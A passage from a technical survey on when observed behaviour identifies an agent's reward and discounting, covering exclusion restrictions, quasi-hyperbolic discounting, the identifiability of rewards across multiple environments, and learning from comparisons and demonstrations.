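Another common assumption is that the reward depends only on the state, not on the action. This is plausible for a robot that has to reach a location, and it can rule out potential shaping. Shaping adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward, so if transitions are deterministic and the rewards before and after shaping both depend only on s, the potential Φ must be equal at all states that can follow s. If every two states are connected by a chain in which each pair of neighbours can follow the same state, Φ is constant, and behaviour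 determines the reward up to a constant.

*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) uses a condition on the transitions called decomposability. The paper proves that if this condition holds and the true reward depends only on the state, then a state-only reward that explains the behaviour will also work in environments with different transitions. It also proves that a reward must depend only on the state to carry over to every possible environment.

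Even a state-only reward can be unidentifiable when transitions are random. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which every action leads to every state with equal probability, and one state's reward is 10 higher than the others'. The agent cannot make that state any more likely, so an entropy-regularised agent chooses at random, as it would if all states had the same reward. For state-only rewards to be identifiable, the agent's actions must have enough effect on which states it reaches.

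Kim and colleagues also study rewards that depend on the action. For an entropy-regularised agent with deterministic transitions and a fixed starting state, they prove that behaviour determines the total reward of every trajectory, up to a constant. Recovering the rewards for individual steps from those totals depends on how varied the trajectories are. The analyst can build a matrix with a row for each trajectory and a column for each state-action pair, where each entry counts how often the pair occurs in that trajectory. With γ = 1, the totals determine the individual rewards if the matrix has full column rank, meaning that no column is a linear combination of the others. The gym has three trajectories and five state-action pairs, so its matrix cannot have full column rank.

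These theorems are for exponential agents, but the state-only restriction can also narrow a naive agent's possible rewards to one. In the gym example with k = 1, the only state-only reward that fits gives 2 for being at the gym and −2 for the state after exercising. (The reward for the starting state affects no choice, so it can take any value.) These values describe someone who likes being at the gym and dislikes being fit. The restriction fails here because the effort comes from the action of exercising, which the agent can avoid by going home from the same state.

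Making the workout a state of its own would not fix this, because there would then be three unknown rewards, for the gym, the workout and fitness, and still only two choices to infer them from. Only one state can follow the workout, so nothing links that state to the others, and moving reward between the workout and fitness would again leave behaviour unchanged.

### Exclusion restrictions

Anchors and state-only rewards help mainly when the analyst knows how the agent discounts. To learn the discount factor as well, economists look for a variable that changes the agent's prospects but not its present reward. If the agent's choices respond to this variable, the agent must care about the future, and the size of the response indicates how much. The assumption that the variable doesn't affect the present reward is called an exclusion restriction.

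For example, suppose that some of the student's exams carry a prize, which raises the reward for sitting them from 10 to 11 but does not change the reward for working in the evening. The entropy-regularised student with γ = 0.9 works on 75% of evenings before an ordinary exam and 87% before a prize exam. Once prepared, the student skips 12% of ordinary exams and 5% of prize exams.

The negative logarithm of the probability of skipping the exam measures how much more it is worth to have a choice between the exam and the beach than to have only the beach. This is 2.13 for ordinary exams and 3.05 for prize exams, so the prize adds 0.92 to the value of being prepared. The prize adds 0.83 to the log-odds of working the evening before, so the discount factor is 0.83/0.92, or about 0.9. This calculation assumes that the beach is worth the same after both kinds of evening, but the analyst does not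 need to know how much it is worth.

In longer problems, the value of the next state includes rewards further in the future, so it depends on the discount factor too. Abbring and Daljord (2020), in *Identifying the discount factor in dynamic discrete choice models*, work out what can then be learned about an exponential agent. They give one reference action a reward of zero in every state, and assume that some other action has the same reward in two particular states. Subtracting the log-odds of that action in one state from its log-odds in the other removes the unknown reward and leaves

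L = γ ΔP (I − γP₀)⁻¹ m

- L is the difference in log-odds between the two states.
- ΔP is the effect of the action on the probabilities of the next states, compared with the reference action, in the first state minus the second.
- P₀ is the matrix of transition probabilities under the reference action.
- m lists the negative log-probability of the reference action in each state.

The inverse matrix equals the sum I + γP₀ + γ²P₀² + …, which adds up the later consequences. Everything except γ comes from the data.

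Such an equation can have more than one solution, although applied researchers had often assumed otherwise. Abbring and Daljord give an example with three states in which discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 fit equally well. An agent may respond weakly because it cares little about a large difference in its prospects, or because it cares a lot about a small one, and the size of the difference depends on γ. Abbring and Daljord prove that, unless the equation holds for every γ, its solutions are isolated, with only finitely many below any bound less than 1. Abbring and colleagues later proved that there are at most as many solutions as states.

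The solution is unique in some common problems. In a well-known study by Rust, for example, the fleet manager Harold Zurcher decides when to replace bus engines. A new engine resets the mileage to zero, so what happens after a replacement does not depend on the old mileage. This removes the later terms of the sum and makes the equation linear in γ. Magnac and Thesmar had earlier obtained a linear equation for general problems by assuming that two states offer the same value for a particular sequence of present and future choices. It is hard to think of evidence for such an assumption, whereas people can often judge whether two situations feel the same today.

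Abbring and Daljord point to a study of drug purchases under Medicare, the American public health insurance programme. Patients paid 25% of their drug costs until their annual total reached $2,510, and then paid the full price up to a higher limit. A drug costs a patient the same at any total below $2,510, but a patient with a higher total is closer to losing the discount. A patient who cares about the future should therefore cut back before reaching the threshold.

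A second exclusion restriction can help. In another example, one restriction allows discount factors of 0.17 and 0.90 and the other allows 0.07 and 0.90, so only 0.90 satisfies both. With sampling error, however, the solutions become 0.25 and 0.68 for one restriction and 0.16 and 0.91 for the other, and the right answer is no longer obvious. An exclusion restriction can also conflict with the data, because sometimes no discount factor between 0 and 1 solves the equation. But a false restriction can also fit the data perfectly well and go undetected.

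*Identification of Time Preferences in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Schneider, 2020) avoids multiple solutions by using changes in the options people will have later. Suppose the student learns that the exam is cancelled, leaving the beach as the only option after working. The chance of working falls from 75% to 31%, which lowers the log-odds by 1.91. The lost option was worth 2.13, so γ is 1.91/2.13, which is again about 0.9. Schneider's general formula is also a simple ratio. It requires two states with the same rewards and transition probabilities but different chances of losing an option, but it does not require fixing the reward of any action. This result and that of Abbring and Daljord both apply to exponential discounting.

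### Separating present bias from patience

Quasi-hyperbolic discounting has two unknowns, β and δ, so identifying them requires at least two exclusion restrictions. Abbring and colleagues show how these restrictions work for a sophisticated agent that makes choices in three periods. As before, the reference action is worth zero. Some other action has the same reward in two states, and this holds in both period one and period two. L₁ and L₂ are the differences in log-odds between those states in periods one and two, and m₂ and m₃ are the values of m in periods two and three.

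Working backwards, the agent has no future to consider in period three, so its observed choices give the value of each state directly as m₃. In period two it discounts that value by βδ:

L₂ = βδ ΔP m₃

This equation gives βδ, as long as ΔP m₃ is not zero. It cannot separate β from δ, and neither can more restrictions in period two, because the agent is looking only one step ahead.

In period one the agent looks two steps ahead, and it knows that it will disagree with its later self. From its present point of view, the rewards in period three matter δ times as much as those in period two. In period two it will act as if they mattered only βδ times as much. The value it gives to the states of period two is therefore

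V₂ = m₂ + βδP₀m₃ + (δ − βδ)P̄₂m₃

The first two terms are what the later self thinks its situation is worth. The third adds back the part of the period-three value that the later self will neglect, where P̄₂ contains the transition probabilities that result from the choices it will actually make. The restriction in period one then gives

L₁ = βδ ΔP V₂

Since βδ is already known, δ is the only unknown left, and it enters linearly:

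δ = βδ + [L₁/(βδ) − ΔP m₂ − βδ ΔP P₀m₃] / (ΔP P̄₂m₃)

Dividing βδ by δ then gives β. This requires βδ and ΔP P̄₂m₃ to be nonzero. (The paper's own formula for δ has a wrong sign on one term.)

The algebra tests whether exponential discounting leads to a contradiction. If the agent discounted exponentially, the discount factor that explains its choices in period two would also explain its choices in period one. If that factor does not explain both, the agent must weigh period three against period two differently depending on when it chooses, which is a preference reversal.

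With more periods, the two equations become polynomials and can have several solutions. Abbring and colleagues prove that if the restrictions apply in periods t_a and t_b out of T, at most (T − t_a)(T − t_b) pairs of β and δ fit, unless the polynomials share a common factor. With an infinite horizon and J states, the bound is J². These bounds can be loose. In the three-period case, the bound is two, but only one pair fits.

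Even when β and δ are identifiable, they are hard to estimate separately. Apart from the product βδ, δ appears only in the correction for the later self's neglect, and that correction usually has little effect on choices. Abbring and colleagues simulated one million agents with β = 0.8 and δ = 0.5, choosing over three periods in an environment with six states. Given the exact choice probabilities, their method recovered both values. In 100 simulated data sets, the estimates were spread along the curve βδ = 0.4, so the product was estimated fairly precisely but the separate values were not. An exponential model fitted to such data gave a discount factor of 0.40, so a present-biased agent would look consistent but very impatient.

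They also applied the method to margarine purchases. They assumed that the current price of a rival brand does not change the pleasure of eating this one, though it helps to predict future prices. Buying a brand also makes a household more loyal to it. With 120 states, this assumption gave 3,400 usable pairs of states. They could not release the quasi-hyperbolic estimates because of restrictions on the data. An earlier analysis of the same data, which assumed exponential discounting, found a weekly discount factor of 0.41. This is implausibly low as a measure of long-run patience and could partly reflect present bias.

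### The mammography study

The best-known application of exclusion restrictions to present bias concerns breast cancer screening. Fang and Wang (2010), in *Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, asked whether present bias explained why about a quarter of the women in their data did not have mammograms as recommended. Present bias is a possible explanation because a mammogram is unpleasant now and may prevent illness or death later. Their model allows for partial naivety, so the expected present bias β̂ is a third unknown.

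One of their excluded variables was whether a woman's mother was still alive or had died after the age of 70. They assumed that this affects a woman's future health but not how she feels about having a mammogram today. They estimated β at about 0.72 and β̂ at about 0.99, so the women appeared to be present-biased and almost completely unaware of it.

In the version published in 2015, Fang and Wang claimed that exclusion restrictions identify β, β̂ and δ for almost all data sets that the model could generate. *A Comment on “Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting”* (Abbring and Daljord, 2019; published in the *International Economic Review* in 2020) shows that the proof does not support this claim. The proof relies on having more equations than unknowns. A theorem from differential topology then implies, under a condition that Fang and Wang did not check, that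 almost no conceivable data set satisfies all the equations. Fang and Wang concluded that only the true parameters could fit the data. But any data that the model generates are among the exceptions, and the theorem does not determine how many parameter values fit those.

For example, suppose a model has two unknowns, a₁ and a₂, and predicts that three observed numbers will all equal a₁ + a₂. This gives three equations in two unknowns, and almost no set of three numbers satisfies them. Numbers that do satisfy them determine the sum, but not a₁ or a₂ separately.

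This criticism invalidates the proof that the model is identifiable, but it does not show that the estimates are wrong. Abbring and colleagues think the model may still be identifiable. Until someone proves that it is, other combinations of β, β̂ and δ might explain the women's choices equally well, including some with much more self-knowledge. The exclusion restriction is also open to doubt, since a woman whose mother died young may find the test more frightening.

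### Actions that end the problem, and agents without a result

Some problems include an action after which there is nothing left to decide, such as paying off a loan. Abbring and colleagues report that Daljord, Nekipelov and Park proved in 2019 that exclusion restrictions can identify the whole discount function in such a problem, without assuming that it is exponential or quasi-hyperbolic. This is the most general positive result for discount functions discussed here.

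Wang (2021), in *Identification of hyperbolic discount factor in dynamic discrete choice model*, considers borrowers who can end a loan immediately by refinancing, or end it by defaulting twice in a row. A default therefore ends the loan if the borrower has just defaulted, but otherwise the borrower can still continue. Comparing the odds of defaulting in these two situations provides information about the value of continuing. Under further assumptions about how the rewards for the different actions are related, Wang argues that β and δ are identifiable if the analyst fixes the reward for refinancing in just two states, instead of in all of them.

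Wang argues that fixing two unknowns should be enough because there are two more unknowns than equations. The argument assumes "proper rank conditions" without stating them. As in the mammography proof, counting equations does not guarantee a single solution.

Wang's simulation is more encouraging than the one by Abbring and colleagues. With 30,000 borrowers and true values of 0.5 for β and 0.8 for δ, the estimates were 0.50 and 0.80, with standard errors of 0.04 and 0.02. But Wang assumed that rewards are linear in the amount of credit left, with eight parameters in all, while Abbring and colleagues let the unrestricted rewards take any value. Much of the precision may come from assuming a simple shape. An exponential model again produced a discount factor, 0.42, close to the product βδ, 0.40, and it mispredicted how borrowers would respond to a subsidy for defaulting.

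The identification results by Wang and by Abbring and colleagues both require a sophisticated agent, meaning one that correctly predicts its later choices. An analyst who observes those choices therefore also knows what the agent expected. A naive agent expects to make choices that it never makes, so the analyst can't observe them and must infer them from the agent's rewards. Those rewards are also unknown, so the backward calculation no longer leaves an equation in β and δ alone.

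Partially naive agents add another unknown, β̂. In 2019, Abbring and Daljord described the general case of partial naivety as an open question. Mahajan, Michel and Tarozzi have a positive result for a three-period model, in work that uses people's stated beliefs as the excluded variable. None of these quasi-hyperbolic results covers an agent with d(t) = 1/(1 + kt), for which the ratio between successive weights keeps changing after the first step. They also don't cover a resolute agent, whose choices depend on how long ago it made its plan.

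## Behaviour in other tasks

Anchors and exclusion restrictions only help an analyst who already knows something about the reward. An analyst can also observe the agent in a second task. If the reward stays the same while the environment or the discount factor changes, a candidate reward must explain the choices in both tasks. Each task leaves some shaping changes to the reward undetectable, but only those undetectable in both tasks remain possible. For example, the student's two rewards R and R' predict different behaviour when γ falls to 0.5, so observing a less patient student with the same reward for a few evenings would distinguish R from R'.

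### Recovering the reward from two environments

Suppose an agent lives in town A or town B, and each day it either stays or moves. It is entropy-regularised with γ = 0.9, and its reward depends on the town and the action. In the first environment every move succeeds. In the second, half of all moves fall through and the agent stays where it was. Let x and y be the potentials of A and B in the first environment, and u and v their potentials in the second. Shaping then changes the rewards by these amounts:

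| Action | First environment | Second environment |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | −0.1x | −0.1u |
| Stay in B | −0.1y | −0.1v |
| Move from A | 0.9y − x | 0.45v − 0.55u |
| Move from B | 0.9x − y | 0.45u − 0.55v |

A change to the rewards leaves behaviour the same in both environments only if the two columns agree. The rows for staying give u = x and v = y. The row for moving from A then becomes 0.9y − x = 0.45y − 0.55x, so x = y. The only change that meets these conditions adds the same number to every reward. Observing behaviour cannot rule this change out, because the problem never ends and every course of events gains the same amount.

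Cao and colleagues prove the general result. For each environment, the observed policy and a value function V together determine the reward:

r(s, a) = (1/η) log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(S')]

Suppose two different rewards both fit the behaviour in both environments. Let w be the difference between their value functions in the first environment and w̃ the difference in the second, where the discount factor is γ̃ and the expectation is Ẽ. The change in reward must be the same in both, so for every state and action

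w(s) − γE[w(S')] = w̃(s) − γ̃Ẽ[w̃(S')]

Cao and colleagues call the pair of environments value-distinguishing if this equation forces w or w̃ to be constant. If w is a constant c, the left side is (1 − γ)c, so the two rewards differ only by a constant. The behaviour in a value-distinguishing pair therefore determines the reward up to a constant, provided that some single reward fits both environments.

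This definition is hard to check directly. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn it into a condition on one matrix. Write T¹ₐ and T²ₐ for the transition matrices of action a in the two environments. Each action contributes a block of rows

[ I − γ₁T¹ₐ   I − γ₂T²ₐ ]

and the analyst stacks the blocks. With n states the matrix has 2n columns, and the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2n − 1. The missing dimension is the constant. In the example of the two towns there are four columns and the rank is three. The matrix doesn't contain the policies or the reward, so an analyst can check the condition before observing anyone.

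The condition often holds. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random problems with 18 states and five actions, and all had the required rank of 35. On a grid of 100 squares, they recovered the reward from two experts whose moves went in the wrong direction at different rates, and also from two experts who acted in the same environment with different discount factors. In the second case, the condition requires only that the actions differ enough in where they lead.

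The estimates may be poor even if the rank is high enough. In the example of the two towns, the analyst estimates how much more valuable B is than A by dividing a combination of log-probabilities by 0.9p, where p is the chance that a move falls through in the second environment. If p were 0.01 instead of 0.5, the same measurement error would make the error in this estimate 50 times as large. Cao and colleagues recommend checking how close the equations are to being redundant, using the ratio of the matrix's largest singular value to its second smallest.

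### When two environments are not enough

Some rewards remain ambiguous no matter how many environments the analyst observes. Rolland and colleagues prove this for problems with an exogenous variable, such as the weather, whose changes don't depend on the agent or on the other variables. An analyst could add 5 to every reward on rainy days, and the agent would behave as before in every climate, since it cannot make rain more likely.

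An ambiguous reward is often good enough to plan or predict behaviour in a new environment. Rolland and colleagues give a second rank condition for when every reward that fits the observed environments also gives an optimal policy in a new one. It holds when watching an expert in the new environment would add no information about the reward. In a grid world with wind, four experts who faced different wind patterns were enough to plan for an unseen pattern, although the reward was not identifiable. In a model of a firm's investment with random productivity, two experts gave a rank of 552, short of the 799 needed to identify the reward. The learned reward still predicted behaviour when productivity was much more volatile. Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of three known features made it exactly identifiable.

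All these results assume that the analyst knows the discount factors. Rawat and Rust credit Yao and colleagues with showing that experts with different planning horizons identify both the rewards and the discount factors. Two entropy-regularised experts in one environment cannot do this unless the analyst restricts the rewards, as an original calculation shows. Subtracting one expert's equation from the other's removes the reward:

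(1/η)[log π₁(a | s) − log π₂(a | s)] = E[γ₁V₁(S') − γ₂V₂(S')] − [V₁(s) − V₂(s)]

From the choices, we can learn at most the two functions in square brackets on the right. But any other pair of unequal discount factors can produce the same two functions, because each state gives two equations in two unknown values. Every value function has a matching reward, so the new pair fits the data perfectly, and we can't tell which expert is more patient. Adding a third expert with a different discount factor usually removes this ambiguity, provided there are at least four states and the actions differ enough in where they lead.

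### Choosing the environments

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards resolving unidentifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, let the analyst choose which environments to observe. According to Cao and colleagues, suitably chosen environments identify a state-only reward up to a constant and a scale factor, even for an optimal agent. (Rolland and colleagues mention only the constant in their summary, but doubling every reward never changes what an optimal agent does.)

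An analyst who chooses the tasks can narrow down a state's reward quickly. Suppose the analyst knows which states are best and worst, and lets the agent choose between a third state for certain and a gamble on those two. The task ends one step later. If the agent accepts a gamble with a 50% chance of the best state but refuses one with a 25% chance, the third state's reward must lie between a quarter and half of the way from worst to best. Each further task can halve the remaining interval, so ten tasks can narrow it to about a thousandth of the full range.

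Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, study a teacher who knows the reward and wants a learner to infer it. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of features and prove that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the weights ambiguous if another environment allows new trade-offs between the features. Their algorithm first picks environments that together cover all the available constraints on the weights, then picks demonstrations or other feedback within those environments.

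The algorithm was tested on 50 grid layouts with the same reward, ten of which were held back. With demonstrations alone, it used 4.3 environments on average, and the learned reward led to optimal behaviour in the unseen layouts. A teacher that spread the same amount of feedback at random used 5.2 environments, and its learner did substantially worse. On a second set of grids containing lava, the algorithm used 5.5 environments on average and the random teacher used 7.1, and the algorithm's learner was again close to optimal.

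An analyst who doesn't know the reward cannot copy this teacher, because the constraints a demonstration provides depend on the expert's reward. The rank condition for noisy experts avoids this problem.

### Agents that do not discount exponentially

For any kind of agent, a reward has to explain the behaviour in every task, so additional tasks can only narrow the set of possible rewards. But the proofs above don't carry over directly to agents that don't discount exponentially. They require the reward changes that leave behaviour the same to be linear in the potential, and for a naive agent these changes also depend on which plan looks best. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published theorem on when several environments identify the reward of a non-exponential agent.

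Sophisticated agents should be the easier case, at least if the analyst knows d and every episode ends, because their later choices show what they expected to do. In Skalse and Abate's model, the agent expects to take its best action in each later state, which is the action it takes there most often. Once the analyst knows this expected policy, they can write every Q-value as a weighted sum of the unknown rewards. Each task then gives linear equations that the analyst can stack as before, but they can check the rank only after observing the behaviour.

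The analyst still cannot observe a naive agent's plan, so they would have to solve the equations for each plan the agent might have, then keep only the solutions in which that plan looks best to the agent.

Well-chosen tasks can still reveal a lot about a naive agent. In the gym example, knowing the fee left a different reward for every value of k. Suppose the agent is also observed at a second gym, where the benefits take one step longer to arrive. Exercising there is worth x + e/(1 + 2k), where x is the reward for exercising and e the reward for enjoying the benefits. The following figures are an original calculation, with η = 1:

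| k | Exercise | Enjoy | Value of exercising with the extra delay | Chance of exercising | Chance if paid 5 to exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −33 | 48 | −9 | 0.01% | 2% |
| 1 | −16 | 30 | −6 | 0.2% | 27% |
| 2 | −9.75 | 26.25 | −4.5 | 1.1% | 62% |

At the first gym, all three agents exercised 27% of the time. With the longer delay, the value of exercising simplifies to −3 − 3/k, which is different for every k. But an agent with k = 1 would exercise on only about one visit in 400, and estimating such a small probability takes a lot of data. Paying the agent 5 per workout (on the scale where the fee is −1) makes the differences much easier to see.

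With more variants, the analyst needs neither the fee nor a formula for the discount function. Exercising is worth x if the benefits never arrive, x + e if they arrive at once, and x + e × d(n) if they arrive after n steps. For the agent with k = 1, these values are −16 without benefits, 14 with immediate benefits, −1 after one step and −6 after two, so e = 14 + 16 = 30, d(1) = (−1 + 16)/30 = 1/2 and d(2) = (−6 + 16)/30 = 1/3.

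As Abbring and colleagues note, experiments on time preferences usually work this way, varying future payoffs while holding present ones fixed. These tasks don't show whether the agent is naive, because it has nothing left to choose after exercising. In Skalse and Abate's model, the agent's decision to buy a membership can show whether it is naive if the analyst also knows the fee.

Discounting does not affect which of the gambles described earlier is better, because both options deliver their outcomes after the same delay and so have the same discount weight. But these gambles require the analyst to separate a state from its usual causes, which is not possible for a state like fitness that cannot be assigned by lottery.

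### Deadlines as a source of variation

A task with a deadline works like a series of tasks, because the agent faces the same choice with ten periods left, then nine, and so on. For agents that discount exponentially, Cao and colleagues prove that observing these choices can identify a reward that doesn't change over time, up to a constant. The result requires that the analyst know the reward at the end, that the agent be able to reach every state, and that its actions allow enough variety in how long it spends in each.

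*Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (Tsubota, 2022) uses deadlines to study sophisticated quasi-hyperbolic agents. With J states, the analyst must find J − 1 pairs of options with equal immediate utility. The agent's choices within each pair then depend only on future consequences, so the analyst can express the value of each future state in terms of the data and βδ. The analyst substitutes these values into the equation that links one period to the next, then subtracts the previous period's equation to remove the utilities, which do not change over time. The remaining equations are linear in 1/(βδ) and (1 − β)/β, which together determine β and δ. The proof requires at least 3J − 1 periods of data and a rank condition.

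However, the proof has a gap. Tsubota allows the two options in a pair to be in different states, and treats the log-ratio of their probabilities as the difference in their values. This is correct only when both options are in the same state, because then the denominators of the two probabilities cancel. The proof therefore covers only pairs of different actions that are equally pleasant in the same state, which are harder to find. The idea may still work, because comparing the same choice in the same state at two dates also removes the unchanging utilities, but this would need a new proof.

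Tsubota's simulations use maximum likelihood, so they don't rely on the faulty step. They have five states, two actions and 16 periods, and assume that utility is linear in the state. With 10,000 agents and true values of 0.85 for β and 0.9 for δ, the average estimates were 0.83 and 0.89. But the standard error for β was 0.20, which is larger than the gap between 0.85 and 1, so a typical sample of this size could not rule out exponential discounting. The utility estimates were much more precise, with standard errors of about 0.01 or less.

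### Learning how someone plans from tasks with a known reward

If the analyst knows the reward in some tasks, the agent's behaviour in those tasks can reveal its discount function or its whole planning process. The analyst can then use this information to infer unknown rewards in other tasks.

Schultheis and colleagues developed a method for the first step. They observe when an agent switches from one action to another, and reason that the two actions are equally good at that moment. For each candidate discount function, they compute the values of both actions at the observed switching times, and look for the function that minimises the squared differences between them. Their hyperbolic discount function, (1 + t/b)^(−a), has two unknown parameters, a and b. If steady rewards can go on for ever, a must be greater than 1 for the total value to be finite.

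The paper tests the method on two simulated problems. In one, an agent can spend its income or invest it at a varying interest rate. In the other, the agent moves along a line with a small reward nearby and a larger one further off. The tests added noise to the switching times and evaluated the fit on grids of 121 and 225 parameter pairs. The best fits were close to the true parameters, but the paper includes no human data.

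The simulated agent keeps to its first plan, so if the method were applied to a naive agent, it would attribute that agent's changes of mind to the wrong cause. As with any resolute agent, the analyst also has to record how much time has passed. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) trains artificial agents with general discount functions and finds that a method that lets the policy depend on time earns higher returns than one that doesn't.

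Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, try to learn the whole planning process rather than just a discount function. They train a neural network to predict an agent's policy from a map and a known reward. They then freeze the network and, for a new map, adjust the reward until the predicted policy matches the observed one. The known rewards help rule out Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd explanations. For example, a planner that minimises reward would make the wrong predictions on the training tasks.

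Shah and colleagues also simulated their agents, which moved around small grids containing good and bad squares. Some were naive or sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, while others misjudged probabilities or looked only a few steps ahead. Learning the planner could give better inferred rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But the network was only an approximate planner, and its errors worsened the results far more than learning the bias improved them. An exact planner with a slightly wrong model of the agent did better. Shah and colleagues expected the method to improve with better planning networks, so this result reflects the limits of 2019 networks more than a flaw in the idea.

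### Whether the reward and the discounting stay the same

An analyst can partly test the assumption that two tasks share the same reward. With n states and k actions, two tasks give 2n(k − 1) independent choice probabilities, and there are only nk − 1 unknown rewards after allowing for the constant. The two towns give four numbers for three unknowns, which leaves one check. Ten states and four actions would leave 21 checks. If no reward fits both tasks, then the reward, the discounting or the behavioural model must be wrong for at least one of them, though the mismatch alone doesn't show which. A good fit is weaker evidence, because some differences in reward between the tasks would also produce a good fit.

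The assumption is more plausible for one person in two environments than for two people with different discount factors. Patient people may also enjoy exercise more, and the analyst would then mistake a difference in taste for an effect of patience. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one expert adapt as the environment changes, which avoids comparing people but still requires the expert's tastes to stay fixed.

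The assumption that people plan in the same way across different kinds of task is harder to defend. Shah and colleagues call it strong, because people may use different rules of thumb in different domains. The tasks whose rewards an analyst can be most confident about often involve money, and present bias is weakest for money.

Cheung and colleagues' estimates for money and for other rewards differ enough to change the advice. Suppose exercising costs 16, the benefits are worth 20 one step later, δ is 1, and the person's β for exercise is 0.75. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1 to them. An analyst who knows the cost, but measured β as 0.938 in a task about money, would infer that the benefits are worth 15/0.938, or about 16. By the long-run criterion, the analyst would conclude that exercising has no net benefit for this person, when its net benefit is actually 4.

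## Comparisons, stated plans and commitment choices

An analyst who studies someone's behaviour in other tasks has to assume that the person discounts the same way everywhere. Asking questions about the original task avoids this assumption. The analyst could ask the gym agent to compare two courses of events, say what it plans to do, or choose whether to restrict its own later options.

### Ranking data sources by what they cannot detect

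Treating a data source as a function from rewards to data also gives a way to rank sources. Source f is no more ambiguous than source g if any two rewards that give the same data in f also give the same data in g. In that case, g adds nothing to unlimited data from f. Skalse and colleagues prove that if each source can separate some pair of rewards that the other cannot, the two together leave less ambiguity than either alone.

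As with two tasks, a reward change stays hidden only if it can't be detected from either source. For example, S'-redistribution can't be detected from exact Q-values, and some kinds of potential shaping can't be detected from the exact returns of complete episodes. A change hidden from both would need a potential with Φ(s) = γE[Φ(S')] for every action, and since γ is below 1, only Φ = 0 satisfies this. The two sources together therefore determine the reward of every transition the agent can reach.

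### What comparisons reveal

In a comparison, a person sees two courses of events and picks the better one. The usual model is the Boltzmann formula again, with returns in place of Q-values:

P(first preferred) = exp(ηG₁) / [exp(ηG₁) + exp(ηG₂)]

Skalse and colleagues work out which reward functions remain possible after unlimited comparisons by a person who discounts exponentially. This depends on what the person compares and whether their answers are noisy.

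| What the person compares | Changes to the reward that remain undetectable |
|---|---|
| Fragments of any length, with Boltzmann noise | None, except for transitions that cannot happen |
| Complete courses of events, with Boltzmann noise | Shaping with the same potential at every starting state |
| Fragments, without noise | Positive rescaling, and in some environments other changes that keep single-step rewards in the same order |
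| Complete courses of events, without noise | At least rescaling and shaping with equal starting potentials |
| Lotteries over complete courses of events, without noise | Exactly rescaling and shaping with equal starting potentials |

The three rows for complete courses of events also leave open the rewards of transitions that the agent can never reach.

In the example of the student with the exam, an evening of work followed by the exam is worth 9 under both R and R', the film 8, and work followed by the beach 7.2, so comparing whole evenings cannot separate the two rewards. Including courses of events that start in the Prepared state can separate them, because starting there and sitting the exam is worth 10 under R and 0 under R'. This comparison would also show whether a tutor should put the student in that state, which the student's own choices could not show.

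Comparing fragments reveals even more about the reward. A fragment that ends right after the student works is worth 0 under R and 9 under R'. With η = 1, a student comparing that fragment with the film would prefer it 0.03% of the time under R and 73% of the time under R'. Noisy comparisons of fragments leave so little ambiguity about the reward because comparing a single step with nothing reveals that step's reward directly.

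These results depend heavily on the kind of noise in the answers. Boltzmann noise, unlike many other kinds, makes it possible to infer how much better one option is than another. Noiseless answers give only a ranking, which may not be enough to plan with when outcomes are uncertain. If we know only that the student ranks the exam above the film and the film above the beach, we can't tell whether working is worthwhile when the exam has an even chance of being cancelled, but we could tell if the student also compared lotteries.

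People may also judge a fragment by its regret, which is how far its actions fall short of the best ones available, rather than by the reward it contains. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) cites Knox and colleagues for the finding that this regret model has more desirable identifiability properties. But the regret model cannot separate R from R'. Under both, working has a regret of 0 and the film a regret of 1, so the student prefers the working fragment 73% of the time. The return model predicts the same percentage under R'. If R was the true reward and the student was judging by regret, an analyst who assumed the return model would therefore wrongly conclude that the student loves working.

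### Combining comparisons with demonstrations

For a noisy exponential agent, unlimited comparisons of complete courses of events reveal everything that demonstrations do, but demonstrations reveal more when there is little data. Larian and colleagues gave a learner five pieces of feedback of one type and measured how many reward functions remained possible. Demonstrations left the fewest, because each one implies that the chosen actions were better than all the alternatives, whereas a comparison rules out only one ordering. With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the fewest, because they can cover courses of events that a good demonstrator would never choose.

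This suggests starting with demonstrations and then asking for comparisons. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) did this for robots, assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. One demonstration gives a rough distribution over the weights, and the robot then chooses questions that would narrow it down. In simulations, one demonstration and 10 questions gave the same accuracy as questions alone did with 30 in a driving task, 35 in a Moon landing and 20 with a robot arm. More demonstrations did not always help, since three gave worse results than one for the robot arm, which is hard to control.

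They also had 15 people train a real robot arm in two ways, once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 questions. Participants judged that the robot did the task better when trained with questions, and they preferred that method. Some robots trained only on demonstrations learned to put too much weight on avoiding an obstacle, and they didn't reach for the goal when the obstacle was closer than in training. Participants did not find answering questions easier, partly because the robot took about 45 seconds to generate each one.

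Later methods handle more kinds of feedback. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, treat all feedback as partial rankings, so a learner can also use examples of what not to do. In tests with simulated feedback, their method beat the standard approach of training on demonstrations and then fine-tuning on comparisons. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, combine demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and emergency stops by giving each its own likelihood and multiplying them:

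P(R | D) ∝ P(R) × Π_m P(D_m | R)

Here D_m is the feedback of type m. In the model, for instance, a person becomes more likely to stop the robot as its mistakes add up. The combined posterior gave better results than any single type of feedback, and the resulting policies were more robust to changes in the environment.

All these methods assume that the different kinds of feedback reflect the same reward and the same way of valuing it. This assumption may not hold because, as Bıyık and colleagues mention, people seem to want self-driving cars to drive more timidly than they do themselves. It may also fail for people whose preferences shift over time.

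### Comparisons made in advance

A person who compares courses of events n steps before they begin values each one at

d(n)R₀ + d(n+1)R₁ + d(n+2)R₂ + …

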